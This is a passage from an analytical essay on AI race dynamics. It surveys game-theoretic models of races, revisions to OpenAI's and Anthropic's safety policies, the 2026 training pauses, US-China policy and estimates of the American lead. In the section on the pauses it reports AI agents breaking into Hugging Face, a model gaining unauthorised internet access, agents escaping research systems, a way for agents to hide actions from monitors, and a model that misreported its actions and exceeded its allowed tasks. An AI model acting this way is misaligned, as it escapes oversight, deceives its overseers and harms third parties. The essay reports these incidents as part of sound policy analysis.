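| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger, because the top two are then more likely to be close in capability. The exception is a race in which capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. Only weak teams take big risks in such a race, and with five teams the winner is rarely weak.

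The paper is best known for its claim that knowledge is dangerous. Teams are always safest when they know no one's capability, including their own, because a team that can't tell where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners will help. According to the abstract, the danger keeps rising as teams learn more about each other, but the body of the paper includes an exception. When enmity and the maximum capability are both low, as in the third row, teams are safer knowing every team's capability than knowing only their own.

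Luck also matters in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues. The better performer is only more likely to win, and a parameter called decisiveness sets how much more likely. Learning a rival's capability can lead states to ease off the race if they discover a wide gap, or to cut their precautions drastically if they discover they are nearly level. In the case they plot, sharing knowledge of both capabilities is safer than secrecy until decisiveness reaches about 6, where a performance lead of 0.2 gives a 77 percent chance of winning. Above that, it is more dangerous. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models states racing to superintelligence and also finds that uncertainty can restrain them. A front-runner that knows exactly what superintelligence requires may race confidently, whereas uncertainty leaves neither side sure of winning.

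Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effect with historical cases. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, Americans learned that they were in a close race, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to a delayed satellite program. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret, and no rival hurried to match it. These cases were chosen to fit the model, so they are weak evidence for it, but they help show that the advice depends on how decisive the contest is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology refines an existing one. By that standard, the contest to build the next language model is probably quite decisive, and publishing how close the rivals are could make that contest worse. The contest to build the first superintelligence is probably less decisive, because nobody yet knows how to build one.

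### Rivals who can watch and respond

The teams in Armstrong's model choose their level of safety once and cannot react to their rivals. Real developers release an AI model every few months and can see some of what their rivals do.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states developing a technology. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. Its knowledge grows over time, and once it has fully mastered the technology, it can no longer cause a disaster. A state therefore benefits from being patient if its rival is patient too.

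In this model, a race can be more dangerous when one side is behind than when the two are level. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that if enmity is moderate, or the laggard is far behind, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. But if enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it cuts corners to get ahead, and the danger falls once it has drawn level. Armstrong's formula, in which a longer lead always helps, leaves out this case because it assumes that the laggard gives up once the gamble isn't worth taking on average. If the race depends partly on luck, a desperate laggard may still take the gamble.

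Making the technology safer can also make a disaster more likely. In an example with enmity 0.3, neither the leader nor the laggard deploys its most powerful version if each deployment carries more than about a 20 percent risk of disaster, and both always deploy it if that risk is below about 17 percent. Lowering the risk from 21 to 16 percent therefore raises the overall chance of a disaster, though further safety improvements eventually bring it down again.

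*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models rival firms that can adjust their speed at any moment, while safety research advances at a steady rate. In the model, there is no danger as long as the most advanced AI stays within what that research can handle, and beyond that point the danger grows with the gap. Suppose that racing side by side raises both firms' profits by 20 percent a year, and that safety research advances half as fast as the firms can. Both firms would then be better off keeping pace with safety research if racing carried a disaster risk of more than about 10 percent a year.

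That alone doesn't guarantee restraint, since each firm might do even better by racing while the other waits. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race when the risk is low and hold back when it is high, even without a government telling them to. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can persist, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their newest models for a while, because a firm that races in secret can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

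This result is more hopeful than Armstrong's, but it assumes that both firms know how dangerous the technology is and agree about it. Developers today disagree widely about the danger. A firm that thinks the risk is 1 percent a year will race even if the true figure is 30 percent.

Fudenberg and Koh's other model, in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), makes stopping permanent. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by the time another month of development would raise profits by a smaller percentage than that month's chance of disaster. If firms learn of a stop slowly enough, racing until disaster strikes can become an equilibrium. Better monitoring doesn't always help, though. A firm that isn't sure whether its rival is reasonable would like the rival to stop first, and quick detection lets it wait with little loss. Faster monitoring can therefore prevent an early stop, although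 still faster monitoring can make one possible again. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that both models may also apply to the United States and China.

In Armstrong's model, knowing how capable a rival is can be dangerous, while *Racing to Ruin* finds that it is useful to know whether the rival has stopped. These findings are compatible because a government could reveal that it had paused a training project without revealing how capable its models are.

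Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, describe the conditions for restraint without building a full model. They argue that developers are more likely to hold back together if they trust each other to do so and have much to gain from it. Restraint is also more likely if a developer would lose little by holding back alone and gain little by cheating, and if shared recklessness would badly hurt everyone. Armstrong's model captures part of this through enmity, but trust plays no role in it because the teams choose only once.

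### When second place is worth having

In Armstrong's model the winner takes everything, which suits a race for a decisive military advantage but not a market in which customers can switch to a later product. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models three AI companies competing for a prize, where arriving early improves a company's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. A company that arrives a year before its two rivals, which arrive together, wins the prize 55 percent of the time. A disaster at any of the companies ruins all three.

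The companies still race. Each month of delay gives safety research more time, which lowers the accumulated hazard, a measure of danger that adds up month by month. Under a common rule that binds all three companies, they accept a month's delay if it lowers the hazard by at least 0.0025, which makes up for getting the profits a month later. A racing company requires a reduction of about 0.083, 33 times as much. Of this, 0.0025 again makes up for the later profits, 0.005 comes from the company counting only a third of the danger it adds, and 0.075 comes from its fear of losing the prize.

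In the model, the racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering for machine learning to AI that surpasses the best human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of disaster. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the chance is 6 percent. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition in the model to match that speed. Only the figures for the common rule are results, and under that rule the companies put less than a thousandth of their computing power into making AI more capable, a restriction few people expect any government to impose.

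The comparisons within the model are more useful than the totals. When an early arrival matters half as much, the race takes 29 months and the chance of disaster drops to 49 percent, so the single prize in Armstrong's model probably exaggerates the danger. More competitors also make disaster more likely in this model. Two companies take 28 months with a 53 percent chance of disaster, while four take less than 15 months with an 81 percent chance.

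If one company slows down alone, its rivals slow down only partly, and safety improves much less than under a common rule. A rule about safety spending also loses some of its effect, because companies respond by shifting computing power from customers to research and racing faster. In Gan's model, raising the share of computing power that every company devotes to safety from 5 to 25 percent lowers the chance of disaster only to 54 percent. Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 in which six American companies accepted safety controls and audits. In the model, the accord can lower the risk but doesn't slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed.

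If every company immediately published all its research findings in full, none could get ahead and there would be no race. Gan points out that foreign rivals would also get these findings. The model leaves this out, which is a large omission for competition between countries.

The assumption of a single winner also makes Armstrong's model too optimistic. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses safety 0.4, but the laggard's safety is only 0.2. The laggard's lower safety does no harm if its AI never runs, but the United States and China would very likely both run theirs. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the more the loser's precautions count, the fewer precautions both sides take, because each bears the full burden of its own precautions and gets only part of the benefit. When both sides' precautions count equally, enmity is 1, and neither side knows its capability, each takes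 half the precautions it would take if only the winner's counted.

### Safety that makes the product better

In Armstrong's model, each unit of safety reduces speed by the same amount. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives a reason to think that speed does come at the expense of safety. Safety researchers use current AI systems in their work, and if developers replace each system twice as quickly, researchers have half as long to learn from it before a more capable one arrives, so less safety research is finished by the time AI reaches any given level of capability. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) builds a similar idea into a two-player race, in which waiting improves safety at the same fixed rate for both players. It acknowledges that in reality each side can choose how much to spend on safety research, and that there may be more than two racers.

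But some safety work pays for itself. A model that follows instructions reliably is less likely to do something harmful, and it is also easier to sell, because customers will leave a company whose AI deletes their files.

The formula changes if the first 0.3 of safety doesn't put a team at a disadvantage. No team has a reason to go below 0.3, and a leader that is 0.2 ahead can choose 0.5 whatever the enmity, since even a rival that takes no precautions that put it at a disadvantage can't catch up. At enmity 1, that is two and a half times the safety in the original model. Competition then reduces only the precautions that customers don't pay for. Unfortunately, these probably include many that matter for preventing the worst disasters, such as delaying a profitable model to find out whether it is deceiving its testers.

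### Who suffers, and when a rule helps

In Armstrong's model, a disaster is equally bad for everyone. But a government might think it would fare better than its rival, for example because its economy depends less on AI. Suppose the laggard believes it would keep a quarter of the value of winning even after a disaster. It then has less to lose by gambling, and the same algebra lowers the leader's safety level from 0.4 to 0.3. The result depends on the laggard's belief, so convincing a rival that it would not escape a disaster makes the race safer even if nothing else changes.

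*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) starts with a risk that falls only on the teams that take it. A team that skips safety precautions works *s* times as fast but loses everything with probability *p*. If all teams skip them, the prize comes *s* times sooner, and each team keeps what it wins with probability 1 − *p*. All teams do better if they all take precautions when *s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, or equivalently when *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*s*. For example, if skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast, the risk must be above one third for this to hold.

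A reckless team that meets a careful one takes the whole prize instead of half, so teams can end up reckless even when they would all be better off careful. If teams copy whoever is doing well, they end up careful only when *p* is greater than 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 0.78. Between 0.33 and 0.78, all teams would prefer a careful race but end up in a reckless one, so a rule against recklessness makes them better off. Above 0.78, fear alone keeps teams careful and the rule has no effect. Below 0.33, the rule only delays the benefits.

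These figures apply to a short race for a very large prize. In a long race, careful teams usually do well without a rule, and Han and colleagues find conditions under which governments should encourage risk-taking. The same zones appear when competitors share the damage from a disaster, or when there are more than two teams.

The finding that a rule can do harm depends heavily on whose losses count. Han and colleagues measure welfare by the competitors' average gain. They leave out the public, so a 30 percent chance of disaster falls in the range where speed gives the highest average gain. If a disaster also hurt millions of people outside the race, counting their losses would make a rule worthwhile at a much lower risk.

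### People and language models in the race

There is little evidence on whether people behave as the models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a version of this game. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a one in five chance of being the last. Unsafe choices raised the chance that a winner would suffer a setback, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

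The researchers registered two main predictions before the experiment, and both failed. People took no fewer risks when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and a separate measure of their taste for risk didn't predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns among 338 participants, and the clearest was imitation. In their fullest analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just made one.

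The result in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind did choose unsafe development more often overall. But in the fullest analysis, being ahead made players more careful only if both players had just played safe, and that effect was barely statistically significant. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. The researchers found these patterns only after their predictions had failed, so another experiment needs to confirm them. The players also risked only their own winnings, so the experiment doesn't show how people behave when their recklessness could ruin everyone.

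Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game and extended it to groups of up to five. The models' behavior differed widely, and adding competitors had no consistent effect. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the game or miscalculated the value of a choice, and describing the same game differently could change their later choices. Pham and colleagues warn against treating such play as evidence of strategy, let alone as a forecast of what companies or governments would do.

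## Evidence that competition speeds up deployment

The companies' own conduct is better evidence than games played for small sums, which are a poor guide to how companies behave with billions of dollars at stake. If competition makes developers hurry, we would expect them to spend less time testing their models than they once did and to avoid promises that could force them to stop. Both have happened at leading American companies. But in August and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic halted some of their training without any agreement that their rivals would do the same.

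### Shorter tests at OpenAI

Testers had six months to examine GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Two years later they had only days to examine a new model, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, which summarizes an April 2025 *Financial Times* report. Eight people who knew the process told the newspaper that the tests had also become less thorough and had fewer resources, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The word "reckless" came from someone who was then testing OpenAI's models.

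The retellings differ on which rivals were to blame. City AM names Google, Meta and xAI, all American. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) points instead to Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, whose open-weight models anyone can download and run. This is plausible because DeepSeek's R1 model had startled the industry three months earlier, but TechBriefly doesn't identify anyone who gave Chinese competition as the reason. The case for pressure from American rivals is somewhat stronger.

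The closest available comparison is between OpenAI and its own past, since no identical company without rivals exists. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before it launched ChatGPT and started the current competition for customers. By 2025, when it had several serious competitors, testing took days.

But the work had also changed. In April 2025 OpenAI said that it could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that it had built automated tests to keep up. A modest update to a familiar model may need less testing than GPT-4 did. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI's head of preparedness defended the shorter tests, saying that automation gave the company a good balance. Still, some of the complaints came from people who ran the tests, and they would know whether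 automation had made up for the lost months. Competition probably explains part of the cut in testing time, though nobody outside OpenAI can say how much.

### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Four days after the *Financial Times* story, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The rules require adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys a model with "High" capability, which could make known kinds of severe harm easier to cause. But OpenAI says in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

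Before using the clause, OpenAI would have to confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", so a rival's carelessness could lower OpenAI's standard, but not all the way to the rival's. The clause applies to developers in any country, so a release by xAI could trigger it as easily as one by DeepSeek.

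OpenAI also loosened the framework in a way that had no obvious connection to rivals. It removed large-scale persuasion and manipulation from the risks the framework covers, a change that *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) put in its headline. OpenAI said it would address that risk through its rules for model behavior and its limits on political campaigning. Companies revise their safety policies for many reasons, and a weaker rule isn't by itself a sign of racing.

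Anthropic's change was larger because the company had promised more. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 defined AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, says Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the next level's safeguards in place in time. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the models outgrew the company's safety procedures.

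Anthropic dropped that promise on February 24, 2026. An executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The quote suggests that competitive pressure drove the decision, though Anthropic's longer explanations are more complicated.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) emphasized how hard it is to measure danger. Its models had clearly approached some of the policy's thresholds, but Anthropic couldn't tell from tests whether they had crossed them. For example, the models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but these results didn't prove that it was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that more powerful models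 are available by the time they finish. Anthropic also doubted that any company could meet the strictest requirements alone. RAND had judged that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Finally, Anthropic complained that governments had turned toward competitiveness and growth, leaving little interest in safety at the federal level.

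Rivals are more prominent in the policy itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace. The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. But the policy adds that "this situation has not yet arisen". Anthropic gave up a firm promise because of a race it expected, which is weaker evidence of present pressure than the executive's remark suggests.

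The current policy still contains some promises to delay. They apply to what Anthropic calls highly capable models, meaning those that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or would sharply accelerate AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads, and no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
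| All competitors with such models can make that argument | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Competitors are close behind, and at least one of them is careless | Nothing specific |

The first promise resembles the formula by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. The last row covers the case where a rival is reckless. Caution would matter most in that case, but Anthropic has not committed itself to any course of action. A single careless laboratory, whether in California or Hangzhou, could put the company in that position. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it might pause in such cases anyway, and it now says it would "strongly consider"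 doing so.

Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention China, and the policy refers only to competitors in general. American rivals are the more obvious concern, since they are closer in capability and sell to the same customers, but the reasoning would apply equally to Chinese ones.

These explanations come from a company with money at stake. Since February, Anthropic has raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and confidentially submitted draft papers for a stock market listing. A binding promise to stop would worry investors even if no rival were close, and blaming rivals is more attractive than admitting that. Pressure from investors is also hard to separate from pressure from rivals, because investors are paying in large part for the prospect of beating competitors.

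### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, some AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. On August 7, OpenAI concluded that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached "Critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its framework.

OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model improves through feedback on its attempts at a task. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It stressed in *Pacing our model development* that it had not paused all research or training, and that its products were unaffected.

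Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the slowdown caused significant expense and research delays, and that a new monitoring system added an estimated 20 percent to the computing needed for the work it covered. If the system raised an alarm about a serious breach, staff were expected to stop the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. A company interested only in speed wouldn't have accepted these burdens. However, the largest run wasn't on hold for long. OpenAI restarted it on August 28, according to the company's September post *Path to Astra*.

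Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic found evidence that its models had also broken into real systems during testing. In its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic announced that it had halted external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

OpenAI paused again on September 20, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This time the company stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. It then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. Some succeeded by finding previously unknown software flaws, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed work on October 1, after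 11 days, but didn't announce this until October 23.

Outsiders had reason to want a longer review. The Straits Times reports that two independent safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, had found several other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but they had not checked the repairs when they published their findings on October 22, three weeks after training resumed.

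During the September pause, OpenAI also dropped its plan to release its new model GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes described its actions inaccurately and tended to go beyond the tasks it was allowed to perform. "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," said Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems.

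These decisions are hard to reconcile with the idea that competition leaves companies no choice. In February the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down by itself without help from regulators. By the end of September OpenAI and Anthropic had each done so, at least briefly, without an industry truce. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's August slowdown with Meta's acceleration. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the UN Security Council in September that his company had slowed its development before and would do so again. OpenAI faced rivals in both April 2025 and August 2026, but by the later date it had evidence of danger from its own models. That fits Fudenberg and Koh's finding that competitors tend to race when the risk looks low and hold back when it looks high.

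The pauses were short, though, and a company that can pause for 11 days may not be able to pause for six months. OpenAI also had commercial reasons for caution. It has informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, and would want to avoid having to do so again. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have been the easiest of these decisions, because customers wouldn't want a program that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. Competition doesn't erode this kind of safety. A better test of its effects would be a model that worked very well for customers but was dangerous mainly to everyone else.

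In a November 2026 essay, summarized in RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, OpenAI says it paused in September despite losing ground to competitors. It proposes that all leading developers prove their safeguards before passing each new capability threshold, so that careful developers don't suffer commercially. The proposal is some evidence that pausing hurt OpenAI, but the company might also have made it to get credit for its restraint.

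OpenAI's stated policy has also changed since 2025. In September it promised to slow or stop work on any system that it couldn't sufficiently safeguard, with no exception for what rivals do. But it had also announced that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* notes that the real test is whether the emergency measures become permanent requirements. At an August briefing, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, spoke of the urgency of preparing for similar developments outside the company, which suggests that rivals can also be a reason to hurry safety work.

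### Whether competition can raise standards

Anthropic has long argued that competition can improve developers' safety practices, a process it calls a "race to the top". In this view, when one company adopts a good policy, others feel pressure to match it, and the policy eventually becomes an industry standard or a law. Anthropic hoped its 2023 policy would start this process, and in 2026 it assessed the results.

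Anthropic counted other companies' imitation of its framework as a success. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks, and some companies added filters against bioweapons requests that resembled Anthropic's. Anthropic says the two frameworks followed within a few months. That is roughly right for OpenAI, which published its first framework in December 2023, but Google DeepMind took until May 2024.

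Anthropic may not deserve all the credit, because governments were also asking developers for safety policies. The British government asked leading developers to publish theirs before its AI safety summit in November 2023, and sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. An example from September 2026 is easier to attribute to rivalry. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed in an essay to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and the news agency ANI reported that Altman pledged to match the commitment.

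Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. This largely failed because Anthropic was unsure whether its models had crossed the threshold, so it had a weak case to make. Companies can readily copy a document or filter that costs them little, but they have less incentive to copy an expensive delay. Anthropic's own policy reflects this, since the company promises to try to match a rival's better safeguard only if the cost is similar, and doesn't promise to delay for it.

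Imitation does not always raise standards, either. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to respond if a rival was careless, and ten months later Anthropic made its own promises depend on what competitors do. There is no evidence that Anthropic copied the idea, but its decision removed one of the industry's firmest commitments. Players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment also took more risks after their rivals did.

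The best evidence for a race to the top may be the laws that followed it. GovAI observes that company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's rules. OpenAI has since published a separate Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European requirements. A company can abandon a voluntary standard at any time, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause, but it can't abandon a law. This suggests that competition helped produce the voluntary standards, and legislators then made some of them harder to abandon.

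### China as an argument against regulation

American politicians mention China much more often than the companies do in their policies. The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*, told federal agencies to keep AI funding away from states with burdensome AI regulations. It also recommended that the government test frontier models for national security risks, but it presented regulation mainly as an obstacle to beating China.

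Trump made a similar case in September 2026. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, shortly before meeting Xi Jinping, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. On September 26 he told reporters that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, his reason was that America was leading China by a lot and intended to stay ahead.

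In models of AI races, a large lead usually allows the leader to be more careful. Trump drew the opposite conclusion, while other American officials have argued for speed because the United States might not be first. If both a comfortable lead and the risk of losing it count as reasons to avoid regulation, then the size of the lead matters little to the argument. An administration that dislikes regulating business for other reasons would find China a convenient justification, though its fear of China could still be sincere.

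Trump's position then changed within two days. On November 19, at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he again opposed global regulation of AI while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). On November 20, back in Washington, he said that "super intelligence", his preferred term, "may be too super", and announced that he and Xi had agreed on joint guardrails.

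KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, gives some context for the change. A growing number of technology outages in the United States had led Trump to replace the White House's cyber director, and voters of both parties had shown in the midterm elections that they opposed unlimited data center construction. Trump gave no details of the guardrails, so it is too early to say whether they will slow anything. But he changed his position even though China was no less of a rival in November than in September, so domestic problems seem able to change American policy while the competition continues.

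It is also hard to trace a particular release to any of these statements, since Washington had no broad AI law for Trump to repeal. The argument's main effect may be to discourage Congress from passing such laws, and nobody can observe how companies would have behaved under them.

### What Beijing says, and what it requires

Xi didn't publicly confirm Trump's claim that China also wanted to leave AI alone. A few hours later, standing next to Trump, he said the two countries had a responsibility to "develop and manage AI for good" and keep it under human control. This commits China to some control over AI but not to a slower pace. China also stood to gain from sounding responsible, because Xi was asking Washington to loosen its chip export controls at the time.

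China's domestic rules show better than its diplomacy whether Beijing will delay AI products. The Cyberspace Administration requires developers to go through registration and testing, and no US federal agency requires anything similar. Because the testing has mostly been for political content, it shows that Beijing will delay a product to protect the Communist Party's control of information, but it is weaker evidence that Beijing would do so to prevent a catastrophe.

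The Chinese government seems to weigh these rules against growth. In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, the Cyberspace Administration published a draft regulation that would have made companies guarantee the accuracy of their training data. The final version, which took effect that August, only required them to take steps to improve it, and exempted research and development that companies didn't offer to the public. Fear of falling behind America is a plausible reason for the change, but so is pressure from Chinese companies that couldn't have complied with the draft.

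Chinese regulators can also force a product off the market even when competition is fierce. Rules on AI that imitates human companions and personalities took effect in July 2026, and the *South China Morning Post* reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable their humanlike custom agents as a result. Because the rules applied to both companies, neither had to fear losing customers to the other by complying.

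Some Chinese developers have made voluntary promises too. In May 2024, Zhipu joined the Seoul commitments, whose signatories agreed to define what level of risk is intolerable and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangers and be open about their models' limitations, but they did not promise to stop developing or deploying models at a particular level of risk.

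Both the voluntary promises and the registration system have received less public scrutiny than American companies' policies. They also leave an important gap, because the registration rules apply only when a company offers a model to the public. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal testing, and a Chinese company could have the same accident before it had to register its model.

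## How large the American lead is, and whether it allows a slowdown

Most estimates put America's lead over China in AI at four to nine months, depending on which models the testers compare and what they test, though Trump says America is far ahead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would like to gain a year or two for safety work, which is longer than the estimated lead. Whether the lead allows a slowdown depends largely on whether Chinese developers would keep up their pace if American developers slowed down.

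### Counting a lead in months

To measure a lead in months, testers give a Chinese model a set of tasks, find the first American model that scored as well, and count the months between the two releases. If a Chinese model from April matches an American model from the previous August, China is eight months behind. The method works best when progress is steady, because if American progress doubled in speed, the same eight months would mean twice the difference in ability.

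The ChinaTalk newsletter's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. This estimate comes from the research institute Epoch AI, whose Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into a single score. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives a similar figure of six and a half months.

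CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek had described the model as roughly level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which would put it less than three months behind. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, from August 2025, although it nearly matched the best American models in mathematics. CAISI's use of private tests may explain part of the disagreement. Published questions often end up in training data, so a model can do better on them than its general ability suggests.

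CAISI also thinks the gap is widening, while the independent testing company Artificial Analysis finds it fairly steady. The Decoder suspects CAISI of having a political agenda. But CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap is close to Epoch's estimate of seven, so any bias probably affects CAISI's view of the trend more than its estimate of the gap's size.

Even when testers agree on which models match, estimates of the American lead can differ by a month or two because of loose date counting. In July CAISI judged Zhipu's GLM-5.2 comparable overall to Opus 4.6, which National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* describes as about six months older. British testers counted 4.3 months between the same two releases.

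Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out that same month and beat the best American models at front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that visitors see. The ranking came from Arena, which asks people to choose between models' answers, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) based its headline on it. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a large American advantage on a test of writing code that exploits software flaws. CAISI attached a wide margin of error to Kimi's cyber score because it rested on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. The two results are compatible, since a model can be good at designing web pages without being good at breaking into servers.

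In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could grow to as much as nine months because of export controls and American efforts to stop Chinese developers from copying.

### The lag of open models is a different number

The UK's AI Security Institute compares open-weight models with closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. Its figures cover only hacking skills. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

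The open-model lag mainly shows how soon a capability becomes available to everyone, including criminals. The best open models are currently Chinese, so headlines can easily present this lag as China's, as NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* does. If Moonshot stopped publishing its weights, the open lag would probably grow while China's own lag stayed the same. The open lag would shrink if an American company published a better open model, even if no Chinese developer had improved.

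| Tester | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, general ability | About 7 months on average |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier, five fields | About 8 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, most of 2025 | Open and closed models, hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, mid-2026 | Open and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |

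The British and American results for DeepSeek V4 Pro agree fairly well. On 70 tests of narrow hacking skills, the British institute placed it between GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 of November 2025, or roughly five to eight months behind. The lowest British figure for the gap comes from GLM-5.2 on the same tests. According to Clark, the gap is somewhat longer on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a long attack.

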